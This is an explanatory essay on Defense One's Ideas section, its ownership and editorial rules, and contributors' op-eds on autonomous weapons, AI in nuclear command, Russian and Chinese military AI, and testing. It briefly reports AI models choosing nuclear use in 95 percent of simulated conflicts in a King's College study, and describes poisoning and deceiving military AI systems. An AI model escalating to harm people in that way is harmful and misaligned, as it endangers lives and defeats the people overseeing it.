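# Defense One's Ideas Section and the Debate on Military AI Risk

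## What is the Ideas section, and who writes in it?

Defense One is a US news website that covers defence and national security. Its Ideas section publishes commentary, much of it op-eds, which are short signed opinion articles usually written by people outside the outlet's staff. Former officials, think-tank researchers and professors write these articles, mostly to persuade the Pentagon or Congress to do something differently.

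Contributors to the Ideas section argue about artificial intelligence (AI), among other subjects. Some of the debate concerns weapons that choose their own targets, some concerns the use of software in commanding nuclear forces, and much of it concerns less dramatic matters such as testing and purchasing. How much weight an article deserves depends partly on who wrote it and on what terms Defense One published it.

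### From Atlantic Media to GovExec

The site began as a project of Atlantic Media, the company through which the businessman David Bradley then owned *The Atlantic* and *National Journal*. Atlantic Media (2013) announced in May that it had hired the reporter Kevin Baron as executive editor, and the site opened that July. Government Executive Media Group, the Atlantic Media division that published trade titles for federal managers, built and ran it. Ideas was one of five categories at launch, alongside global threats, politics, management and technology, and the site had no paywall, according to Adweek's *Atlantic Media Launches 'Defense One'*. In *Welcome to Defense One*, Baron (2013) promised an entire channel for ideas in which "nothing is sacred".

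Advertising, sponsored articles and live events paid for all this. *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One*, a January 2015 profile in the trade magazine Digiday, reported that eight full-time editorial staff were publishing three or four original pieces a day, and that advertisers since launch included AT&T, PricewaterhouseCoopers and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman. Defense One put its audience at more than 600,000 unique visitors a month, but the measurement firm comScore said the traffic was too low to measure. Defense One's figure is also almost twelve years old, so it doesn't show the site's reach today or its influence on policy.

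In March 2020, Atlantic Media sold a controlling stake in the whole Government Executive group to Growth Catalyst Partners, a private equity firm, and the publishing executive Peter Goldstone (GovExec, *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group*, 2020). Bradley stayed on as an investor and board member. The group, which now trades as GovExec, acquired Washington Technology and Defense Systems, now a section of Defense One, in a 2021 deal (GovConWire, *GovExec Buys Public Sector 360 From 1105 Media*, 2021). In January 2022 it added Forecast International, which sells defence market forecasts (Growth Catalyst Partners, *News Archive*). Growth Catalyst Partners' *Portfolio* still listed the group as a current investment in mid-2026.

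In February 2026 Defense One's parent company, GovExec (2026), described itself as a "sales and marketing intelligence company for government leaders and contractors". Contractors that sell to the Pentagon are therefore both GovExec's customers and a subject of Defense One's coverage, which bears on how to read the site. In the same announcement, GovExec promoted Frank Konkel, who directs the journalism of all its titles, to a second role helping to shape the company's growth strategy.

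### How the section works

Ideas now appears in the site's main menu after Threats, Policy, Business, Science & Tech and Systems. The easiest way to tell where the editors placed an article is to check its web address, which includes the section's name. For example, Warner and Romansky's October 2026 article, *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, has "ideas" in its address.

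Anyone may submit a piece to the Ideas section. Defense One's *Writers' Guidelines* ask for 800 to 1,000 "lively words" on a topic that the author is clearly qualified to discuss. The piece must make a fresh argument and offer at least one recommendation for US defence and military leaders. Authors should answer likely counterarguments, identify the obstacles to their proposal and explain how to overcome them. The editors complain that many unsuccessful submissions spend too many words on the present situation and too few on a solution. Authors should cite evidence with links, never footnotes, and pitch any piece of more than 1,500 words before writing it.

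These rules affect the AI debate. A writer with a thousand words who must end with advice will usually compress the technical case into a few sentences and a link. The format also favours problems that a Pentagon office could fix. A contributor who thinks a risk is real but has no remedy would struggle to meet the brief.

Defense One pays only for original reported articles, so op-ed writers are unpaid. Most of them presumably have an employer that pays for their time or a cause they want to promote. Yet the guidelines don't require writers to declare employers, clients or funders, and they include no standard disclaimer about whose views an article represents. Editors may well ask in private, and individual articles may carry a note on the author. Other outlets have published stricter terms. The Defense Post's *Submit an Op-Ed*, for example, excludes authors with vested commercial or lobbying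 interests.

The Ideas label also covers more than op-eds. In April 2026, the section's front page included podcast episodes and instalments of a monthly series of short stories about future conflict. Around December 2020, Defense One used the same label for interviews from its own events, including those with Senator Angus King and General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command. A count of "contributions by officials" would mislead if it combined such interviews with articles that officials chose to write.

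### A reporter's argument outside the section

It is just as easy to mistake a reporter's article for an Ideas piece, because Defense One's reporters sometimes argue a case. In March 2026 Patrick Tucker, the site's science and technology editor, wrote *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. The danger, according to the rest of the headline, is worse human judgement. At the time the Trump administration was fighting with the AI company Anthropic, in large part over lethal autonomy. Tucker argued that this fight obscured a deeper problem: the Pentagon's hurried adoption of commercial AI tools might weaken the military's ability to tell fact from fiction.

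He drew on three pieces of research about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory warned that wide use of these models makes people think more alike. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, told Tucker that machine-written text hides clues about its author that readers need to judge it. Dehghani also feared that the models' step-by-step style would discourage experienced analysts from making the intuitive leaps that help them spot rare exceptions. Wharton researchers found that users spend less and less time checking the output and rely on it even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Princeton researchers found that a popular chatbot's default manner raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

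Tucker then cited a former senior military official, who said commanders work through their prepared target lists in about two weeks of war and then demand new targets fast. An Anthropic official said the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Anthropic learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, worried instead that military users might come to depend on a single tool that a rogue developer could poison.

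The case is plausible, but some parts are stronger than others. As Tucker presents them, the studies concern users of language models in general, and none measured officers or analysts at work. His statement that there is "scant evidence" of Pentagon safeguards relies on the same former official, who said only that "maybe" nobody had put them in place. The article supports the view that over-reliance is a risk worth measuring, but it does not establish that military judgement has already declined.

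The article is still Defense One's own journalism, not an op-ed or an outside contribution. Its web address places it under Science & Tech, and Tucker is on the staff. He built the piece from interviews, some with unnamed sources, and it doesn't make a recommendation, which an Ideas submission must do.

The article also shows how GovExec shares material across its sites. Nextgov, a sister site on government technology, lists it among Tucker's work, and Washington Technology carries the full text as *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. Readers who find the argument on Defense One and both of these sites are seeing the same article by the same reporter.

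### Contributors and their interests

Outside contributors on AI are hard to classify by occupation. In August 2025 the Ideas section ran *AI is about to reshape command structures* by Benjamin Jensen, who directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to CSIS's *Benjamin Jensen*, he is also a professor of strategic studies at Marine Corps University, a military institution. He is therefore the documented example of both the think-tank analyst and the academic.

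Jensen complained that Napoleon would still recognise the structure of a modern military staff, even though headquarters now deal with air, space and information as well as land and sea. He proposed using AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with limited supervision. His reforms included stress tests of agent-assisted staffs under cyber and electronic attack, but he put most weight on teaching officers how agents work and how to build them.

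American University's website also carries the article, under the title *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), and credits The Conversation, a non-profit outlet that publishes academics and lets others reprint their work. Such copies are convenient for readers, but they can make one person's opinion look like the opinion of several people.

Jensen's longer study of the same subject, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, acknowledges support from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon office responsible for spreading the use of AI. The study recommends sustained experimentation and more computing resources, which such an office would welcome. His lab also built datasets with the company Scale AI for CSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan*. These ties don't refute his argument, and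 the Pentagon-funded study does more than promote AI, since it also insists that people must verify what the machines recommend and take over if networks fail. But a reader weighing a call for more military AI would want to know that the military's AI office paid for the related research.

Samuel Bendett, who writes on Russian military technology, is another repeat contributor on AI. There is less evidence about contributors from government and industry, because Defense One's archive pages give headlines and summaries without bylines, and only some summaries mention the author's occupation. The former officials identified this way wrote mostly on other subjects. In 2026, a former Pentagon chief information officer wrote about cybersecurity rules for contractors, and a 27-year CIA veteran wrote about polygraph tests. The closest to AI is a mid-2025 piece in which a former commandant and a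 futurist drew lessons from Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases and Israel's strikes on Iran. None of these listings identifies an official or a company employee as the author of an op-ed on AI.

Missing bylines matter most where a company has a direct stake. One headline on the April 2026 front page defended Anthropic's model Claude against the Pentagon's charge that it was "woke", and the summary called it one of the most rigorously neutral models. Readers can't tell from the listing whether the writer had any tie to Anthropic.

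Defense One places paid material close to its journalism. In October 2026, a strip of recommended stories at the top of the site mixed news reports with an item about critical munitions, which was labeled "sponsor content" and had a web address in a separate sponsors' section. The label is clear enough for anyone who looks for it. Sponsor content differs from an op-ed because the sponsor pays for its place.

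Ideas has run an attack on the Pentagon and its contractors over space-based missile interceptors, and in 2025 Defense One published a warning that giving the Pentagon $156 billion without a clear plan invited waste and danger. These pieces are a reason not to assume that contractors' money decides what Ideas prints. The commercial setting is a reason to check who is writing, but it is weak evidence about whether they are right.

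### Terms used in the debate

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Because the definition concerns what the weapon does, a weapon can meet it without AI in the modern sense. The Hoover Institution (2025) cites the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the Army's Patriot air defence system as examples. Both have been in service for decades.

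Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires senior officials to approve some kinds of autonomous weapon. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it does not require a human in the loop, though commentators often assume it does. A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before the machine takes it.

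Much of what worried Tucker has an older name, automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It makes having a human in the loop less reassuring, since a person who approves everything is a poor safeguard. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, published by Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, goes further and argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on these systems, more than from the technology itself.

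NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) consists of the people, sensors, procedures and networks through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. AI could be used in many parts of this system, from sorting satellite data to drafting options for a president, so "AI in NC3" does not necessarily mean a machine that can launch missiles.

Militaries use test and evaluation to check whether a system works and how it fails, both before and after fielding it. The checks after fielding matter more for AI than for a gun or a truck, because a software update can change the system's behavior after it has been tested.

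## What did contributors say about autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command?

Defense One has published at least four commentaries on autonomous weapons, dated between 2015 and 2026. None argues for an outright ban, but the contributors differ on whether governments should agree on new limits for some of these weapons or field them under existing law and policy. There is no confirmed Defense One op-ed on AI in nuclear command, so arguments on that subject must come from other outlets.

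### Four articles on autonomous weapons

In April 2015, as UN delegates met to discuss what activists call "killer robots", Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz published *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) in the Ideas section. Defense One's archive lists Horowitz as director of the Ethical Autonomy project at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, had led the working group that established the Pentagon's policies on autonomy in weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The two noted that no government had publicly said it was building autonomous weapons, but saw several reasons one might start. According to the archive's summary, they advised militaries to anticipate and plan for the consequences.

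In *A Great Change is Coming* (2020), Amir Husain urged the Pentagon to move much faster on AI. He and the retired general John Allen had developed the idea of "hyperwar", a conflict so automated that people control few of the decisions. Husain proposed an aggressive programme to put AI into existing weapons as well as new ones. For example, old MiG fighters now in scrapyards could become expendable supersonic drones that fly in swarms. Husain was then the founder and chief executive of SparkCognition, which, as an AI company, could expect to profit from such a programme. The note under the article gives his job.

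Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University and a national security consultant, wrote *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) two months after the fighting it describes. He used the word "swarm" only for drones that communicate and decide together where to go and what to do. By his account, the Israeli drones searched for targets, which mortars and ground-based missiles then struck. There was no sign that the drones chose whom to kill, so a treaty banning autonomous weapons would probably not have covered them. Kallenborn asked the United States to lead talks on rules specifically for swarms. He also wanted cheap defences against swarms around airports and other likely targets, and measures to keep the technology from terrorists, modelled on the UN Security Council resolution meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from them.

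The most recent article is Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), which Forecast International published on its own site on 21 May under Anna Miskelley's byline. GovExec owns both Forecast International and Defense One, so the article is closer to in-house analysis than to an outside contribution, and it makes no recommendation of the kind the Ideas guidelines require. Miskelley wrote about the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), whose budget the White House wanted to raise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year. She warned that the Pentagon was buying swarms before it had decided how to use them.

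### Human control and accountability

Miskelley argued that keeping a human in the loop becomes mathematically impossible once thousands of autonomous systems operate at the same time. An operator who took ten seconds to consider each proposed target would need nearly three hours to get through a thousand.

Kallenborn had made a similar argument five years earlier about swarms of a thousand drones or more. He cited a 2008 study in which one operator could handle only four drones before the mission suffered. He also reported that by 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had confirmed that a person with a brain implant could control an entire swarm. That fits poorly with his argument, though steering a swarm is a different task from judging each of its targets.

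Miskelley's conclusion about policy goes further than her arithmetic supports. Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander might meet that standard by choosing the area, the period and the type of target before launching the swarm. A swarm of thousands of drones could therefore comply with the directive even if no one could approve each strike individually. Her article doesn't address the harder question of whether a decision made in advance is enough judgment.

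Miskelley, Kallenborn and Husain wrote almost nothing about who should answer for an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people. According to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, US policy is that responsibility can't pass to a machine and stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapon.

Three members of the House of Representatives tried to make this more specific in July 2026 with a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9729. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) explains that the bill would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force by such systems. Intentionally lethal uses would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight alone would be enough, and that could mean watching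 a swarm without approving anything it does. Naming a commander would also not make that person better able to prevent a mistake, though it would settle who takes the blame.

### Mistaken targets and the need for speed

Kallenborn objected to very large swarms mainly because autonomous weapons have a limited ability to distinguish civilian from military targets. He wrote that changing a single pixel can make the software classify a stealth bomber as a dog. Errors might kill civilians or friendly soldiers, or accidentally escalate a conflict.

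The pixel example is weaker evidence than it sounds. Researchers get results like this by searching for the one change that will fool an image classifier. They have shown that software can fail where no person would, but not how often a weapon would fail in the field. A fair comparison would set that rate against how often soldiers misidentify targets under the same conditions. Husain answered only with a general call for "safer, more explainable" AI, and he gave no error rate either.

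Scharre and Horowitz supported the argument about speed with a solid example. At least 30 countries had already deployed defensive systems that work under human supervision, because people react too slowly to do the job themselves. Husain extended this reasoning to all of war, from tactics to strategy. Anyone who has to write the rules would naturally think that is too large a step. A gun that protects a ship from missiles fires at fast objects heading towards it, and few harmless things look like that. A swarm hunting for people in a city has a much harder task, and often doesn't need to act within seconds.

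The need for speed is a stronger argument for autonomy in defences against swarms. Kallenborn wanted defences that could hit many targets at once, and these might well need to fire without approval for each shot. His proposed limits would allow such defences, because the limits focused on high-risk weapons such as anti-personnel swarms.

### Jamming, and the evidence from Ukraine

Unlike a remotely piloted drone, a drone that can complete its attack alone doesn't depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Among the Defense One articles, only Husain's comes close to this argument, when it briefly mentions drones that can operate in contested airspace.

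Horowitz, who had by then worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, argued in War on the Rocks in 2025 that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. Jamming gives both armies a reason to automate the last part of an attack, whatever they think of autonomy in general.

It is much less clear that autonomous drones have killed people in Ukraine. Scharre (2024), in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, reported that the Ukrainian company Saker claimed to have fielded a fully autonomous weapon, its own Saker Scout drone. Heller (2023), writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, found it unclear whether anyone had used two other drones, the Lancet and the Punisher, in fully autonomous mode, because a person normally supervises their missions.

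### Would rivals accept limits?

The same uncertainty makes a treaty hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may look the same as one that doesn't. Miskelley reported that DAWG wants software it can load onto any cheap drone frame, so inspectors would learn even less from the hardware. Kallenborn didn't explain how anyone would verify the limits he proposed.

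Kallenborn's political reasoning was more careful. He thought the great powers were unlikely to agree to a broad prohibition but might give up weapons that threatened them without helping them. Husain worried about the United States losing its lead and didn't discuss limits. Kallenborn's bargain works only if a great power thinks a weapon is more useful to its enemies than to itself. A request for $54.6 billion suggests that the US government expects autonomous swarms to be very useful, although the figure doesn't show how much would go to weapons meant to kill people.

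Governments negotiate on autonomous weapons in an expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that Scharre and Horowitz wrote about in 2015. The United States emphasizes human responsibility under existing rules there, which is consistent with Kallenborn's doubts about a ban, but one government's position can't confirm a prediction about all the great powers. A more direct test would be what governments agreed at the convention's review conference in November 2026.

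Officials in Washington have accepted at least part of Miskelley's complaint. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a Senate remark that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". On 5 June 2026, two weeks after her article, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revision will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

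By May, according to Miskelley, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also announced plans for a subordinate command for autonomous warfare, and US Southern Command had established one of its own. She saw these as signs that DAWG would last longer than Replicator, the drone programme it replaced. A permanent command could also write the doctrine for swarms that she found missing. But about $53 billion of the request depended on reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress, so in May most of the funding was still only proposed.

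### AI in nuclear command: who would launch?

The Ideas article closest to this subject is *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits*, which Defense One published around the end of 2021. Its summary is about the danger of blowing up those satellites and doesn't mention AI. The section may have run other articles on the subject. Scharre and Horowitz have both discussed AI in nuclear command elsewhere.

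The wider debate concerns three uses of software: helping to detect and analyse an attack, advising leaders how to respond, and having the authority to launch. Almost everyone rejects the third, but *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) reported on US experts who proposed giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz told the *Bulletin* that automation bias counted against the idea. At a January 2025 debate on AI in the US nuclear enterprise, Scharre argued against giving AI a chance, and Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who had also worked at the defence company Anduril, argued for it. Breaking Defense noted that neither wanted AI to make the launch decision.

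Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took the same position when they met in Lima in November 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, describes their agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial US–Chinese talks, which Brookings helped to convene, with laying the groundwork for the agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites section 1638 of the 2025 US defence authorisation act, which also calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions.

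The agreement is useful, but it covers the use of AI that already had the fewest defenders. Both countries can honour it and still let software shape all the information a leader sees before deciding.

### Warning, and the false alarm of 1983

AI in early warning has serious supporters. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that software can recognise patterns faster than people and so might give leaders more time to decide. The software might also report an attack that isn't happening.

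This happened without AI in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the report because an American first strike with only five missiles made little sense to him, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. Scharre and Michael Depp pointed out in War on the Rocks in 2024 that the early-warning radars hadn't picked anything up either. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction.

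Automation bias could affect such a case at several points. Petrov compared the alert with what he knew about nuclear strategy, but an officer who had come to trust the system might skip that step. Petrov could also see that the satellite and radar data disagreed, and software that merged them into a single confidence score might hide this. If an officer passed that score up, his superiors would have even less reason to question it, because they would assume he had already checked it. Scharre and Depp concluded that keeping humans in the loop is not enough by itself.

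The probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose, hypothetically, that a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.00000099 divided by the sum of 0.00000099 and 0.0001, or about 1 percent. If a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to one in a thousand, an alarm from the same system is about 91 percent likely to be real. Somebody has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm, and an officer who hears that the system detects 99 percent of attacks may not think to do so.

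Better training can't easily fix this. Horowitz told the *Bulletin* that because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, developers would have to train an early-warning system entirely on simulated data. But a program that only flagged inconsistencies, such as a tiny attack that no radar could see, would have supported Petrov's doubts. The case is a good argument against letting software decide whether an attack is real, but a weaker one against using it to check the evidence.

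### Advice to leaders

Peters (2026), acting director of the Heritage Foundation's national security centre, supports using AI to advise on nuclear decisions but not to make them in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, published in RealClearDefense. He wants the Pentagon to build models of Chinese decision-making that would estimate how Beijing might react to an American strike. In his example, US forces destroy a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input among others.

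Peters says it would be irresponsible not to use such models if they predict better than people do. That is hard to establish because, as he says, these situations are largely unprecedented. The record of nuclear crises is too short to show whether events that a model rates at 10 percent happen about a tenth of the time. Without that check, the 10 percent figure is a guess, though it looks like a measurement, and a commander with a few minutes to choose between options may rely on it heavily.

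Peters also cites a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. He sees this as a reason to keep the decision with humans. It should also make him more cautious about AI advice, although playing a leader in a war game is a different task from predicting what a real leader will do.

When War on the Rocks asked Scharre and Depp in 2026 to revisit their article, they replied that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other concerns, though work on it had not stopped.

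## What did contributors say about rivals, Pentagon strategy and testing?

Much of the case for adopting military AI quickly depends on what rivals are doing. Husain, for example, worried that the United States would lose its lead. Defense One contributors who studied Russia and China in detail only partly supported that worry.

### Russia in 2018

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the country that masters AI will "get to rule the world", and some observers suspected he was hinting at secret breakthroughs. Bendett (2018), in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up*, thought the published investment figures were evidence against this. He was then a fellow at the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank. He put Russia's annual domestic investment in AI at probably about 700 million roubles ($12.5 million) and cited an expectation that private-sector investment would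 reach 28 billion roubles ($500 million) by 2020.

The two figures measure different things, so the fortyfold gap between them doesn't mean Russian investment was about to grow that much. The first is an estimate of what the country was already investing each year, and the second is a forecast for private companies. Either could also leave out classified military work. Bendett's conclusion doesn't depend on a precise figure, though. Ten times his estimate would still have been only $125 million a year, while American and Chinese companies were spending billions.

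That July, *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI* (Bendett, 2018) explained that if the defence ministry couldn't outspend its competitors, it hoped to "out-organize them". After a conference in March with the education ministry and the Russian Academy of Sciences, officials released a ten-point plan. Five points were for setting up institutions: a consortium on AI and big data, a fund for expertise in automated systems, a state system for training specialists, a laboratory at the military's new Era research campus on the Black Sea, and a national AI centre. Three more were for monitoring foreign research, holding war games on how AI would change operations, and checking whether AI products met their requirements. The last two were for an annual conference and for discussion of the plan at two forums that August.

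Bendett reported work under way on only one item, the Era campus. He noted that the plan was not yet an official roadmap and had no concrete proposals for involving private companies. In April he had pointed out that Skolkovo, the government's attempt at a Russian Silicon Valley, had fizzled out despite the president's support. That is a reason to doubt that a ministry can make up for a shortage of money and commercial expertise through organisation.

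Bendett wrote that Western militaries "need not be immediately alarmed", except perhaps about electronic warfare. Russian units in Syria, eastern Ukraine and Crimea were collecting the electronic signatures of Western aircraft, ships and missiles, and he expected the Russian military to train machine-learning systems on that data. He also found Russian experts worried that combat machines might behave unpredictably, or that hackers might turn them against Russia's own forces.

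Bendett's figures are a good record of 2018, but they can't show how far behind Russia is now. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019. Its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave its forces long experience with drones and jamming, while Western sanctions made advanced chips harder to buy.

### China and the idea of an arms race

In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) explained what Chinese theorists meant by "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for transforming war through AI and automation. The theorists held that industrial war depended on machines and the wars of the 1990s on information. They expected the next kind of war to depend on decisions, giving the edge to the side that best combines human creativity with machine calculation. They also expected fighter pilots to direct drones from "mothership" aircraft,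 swarms to overwhelm defences, and commanders to break an opponent's will by deciding faster.

Bassler and Noon acknowledged that this proved little. They noted that the theorists' writings were not authoritative, that one of them promised *Star Wars* would "become a reality", and that the Chinese military had not yet adopted a definition of the term, let alone a plan. They could not tell whether China was close to a military revolution or merely following American ideas clumsily.

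They still recommended that the Pentagon develop its command arrangements along with its technology, study how to attack China's highly centralised decision-making, speak more openly about what China is doing, and prepare for a war full of deception. They added that a better understanding of China could spur American efforts "regardless of China's actual progress". That reasoning supports studying a rival, which costs little and is useful either way, but not decisions about how much money to spend or how much testing to skip, since those depend on how close the rival is. Bassler had worked for the Defense Department as a civilian, and the requests in his article are modest, mostly for better analysis.

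Later evidence on China is mixed. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reports that intelligentization has become the focus of China's military reforms, but the title raises the possibility that the PLA expects too much of AI.

P.W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, has followed the subject most persistently. *China's Technology and Military*, by Singer, lists 24 of his Defense One articles, at least five of them about AI or automation, judging by the headlines. Many of the 24 belong to a column called The China Intelligence. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese arms maker Norinco. During an exercise, the system used data from drones to model the battlefield, track targets, plan strikes and order follow-up attacks. Such an exercise shows what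 a company wants to sell and what an army wants to try, but it is weaker evidence of what would work against an enemy who was jamming the drones.

In the column's most useful article for the American debate, *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, Singer and Graham (2025) say that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. The troops also practise feeding junk or poisoned data to the enemy's systems and swamping its computers with noise. Chinese leaders drill their own teams to notice when their machines are wrong.

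This complicates the argument for speed. If China is preparing to fool American AI, a system that the Pentagon fields quickly, after testing it only on undisguised vehicles, may fail in combat. But troops probably won't learn to recognise such tricks until they have the software to practise with. The sensible response would be to field systems early in exercises, with a team trying to deceive them, and to wait for the results before relying on them in war.

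Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, questioned the idea of an AI arms race. Her Defense One article *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) accepted that the great powers were competing over military AI but put the United States in front, citing Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that had begun to use algorithms against the Islamic State. She was still criticising the "arms race" idea two years later, when Gady (2020) interviewed her for *The Diplomat* in *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) makes the same objection, arguing that the story of a race creates risks of its own and that falling behind is not the real danger for any country. A government that believes its rivals will field a weapon next year has a reason to shorten its own tests, and rivals who see it doing so have a reason to do the same.

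### Is the danger delay or haste?

The Trump administration has favored adopting military AI quickly. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting institution, The Nation reports. Three days later, he presented an AI Acceleration Strategy at a SpaceX site in Texas. The department is to use AI in all military functions, according to Machi's *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) says the strategy rests on a single premise, that the side that learns and fields AI fastest will win.

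Among Defense One's contributors, Husain and Jensen had already pressed for faster change. Horowitz made the best argument for their side, though not in Defense One. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, he observes that many large organisations, including the Pentagon, have run impressive pilot projects with language models that never spread any further. The harm from delay is easy to overlook, because people go on making mistakes that the tool might have prevented while a pilot project waits for approval, and no investigator blames those mistakes on the missing software.

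The clearest warning against haste in Defense One is Miskelley's complaint that the Pentagon was buying swarms before it had decided how to use them. The Nation goes further, predicting that casting aside regulations will "almost certainly" produce flawed weapons, exorbitant prices and less accountability. *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, by Abou-Elias and Hartung, raises similar questions about performance and accountability. The Nation's prediction is reasonable, but "almost certainly" is too strong without a comparison to the old rules, which also produced flawed and expensive weapons. The critics would need to show that the new rules are worse.

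Horowitz thinks a "false dichotomy" about acceleration has made the Pentagon's problem worse. He has a point, because good testing can speed up adoption. Officers are more likely to use a tool if someone can tell them when it fails. People who fear haste can reply that software mistakes spread more widely than human ones. An analyst who misreads a photograph affects one target, but if the Pentagon gives every headquarters the same model, they may all misread similar photographs in the same way at once. That risk is a good reason to introduce a model in stages, but not to keep it in the laboratory.

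Several writers doubt that the debate should focus on speed. One article in War on the Rocks calls the choice between gradual modernisation and a complete redesign of the military "utterly binary". Another article there argues that the advantage goes to the military that integrates a capability broadly, even if another country fields the most advanced system first. Broad use requires trained people, infrastructure and policy, and setting a deadline does not provide them. The Carnegie Endowment studied barriers to adoption using autonomous drones as a case study. It expects AI to spread less easily into physical autonomous systems than into intelligence analysis and decision support.

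The war with Iran has already made part of this argument out of date. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike plans, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven, by then a platform run by the company Palantir. It's hard to maintain that the Pentagon can't adopt AI when a combatant command has used it to plan strikes. But the number of targets doesn't show how many AI helped to choose or how often it was wrong, and both figures would help to settle whether the Pentagon adopted it too fast.

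### One word, two tests

In October 2026 Warner and Romansky argued in the Ideas section that the lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible military use of AI. They want common terms across the armed services, government agencies and the world. The Australian air force's summary of their article also lists a lack of reliable data as an obstacle, and mentions a database called AIMID as one tool that could help.

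In War on the Rocks, executives who disclosed that they sell autonomous technology to the Pentagon complained that vendors use "autonomous" for anything from advanced autopilots to fully independent systems. Suppose that an engineering office and a weapons-review board both want to know whether a drone's autonomous mode works. The engineers mean that the drone can reach a set of coordinates without a radio link. They fly it through jamming 100 times, and it arrives 96 times. The board uses the definition in Directive 3000.09, which concerns whether the drone can select and engage targets by itself. The board would have to present the drone with tanks, buses and ambulances and count how often the drone attacked the wrong one.

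The engineers' 96 percent figure doesn't help answer that question. A commander who read only that the drone had passed its autonomy test might send it to hunt for vehicles when no one had tested whether it could tell them apart.

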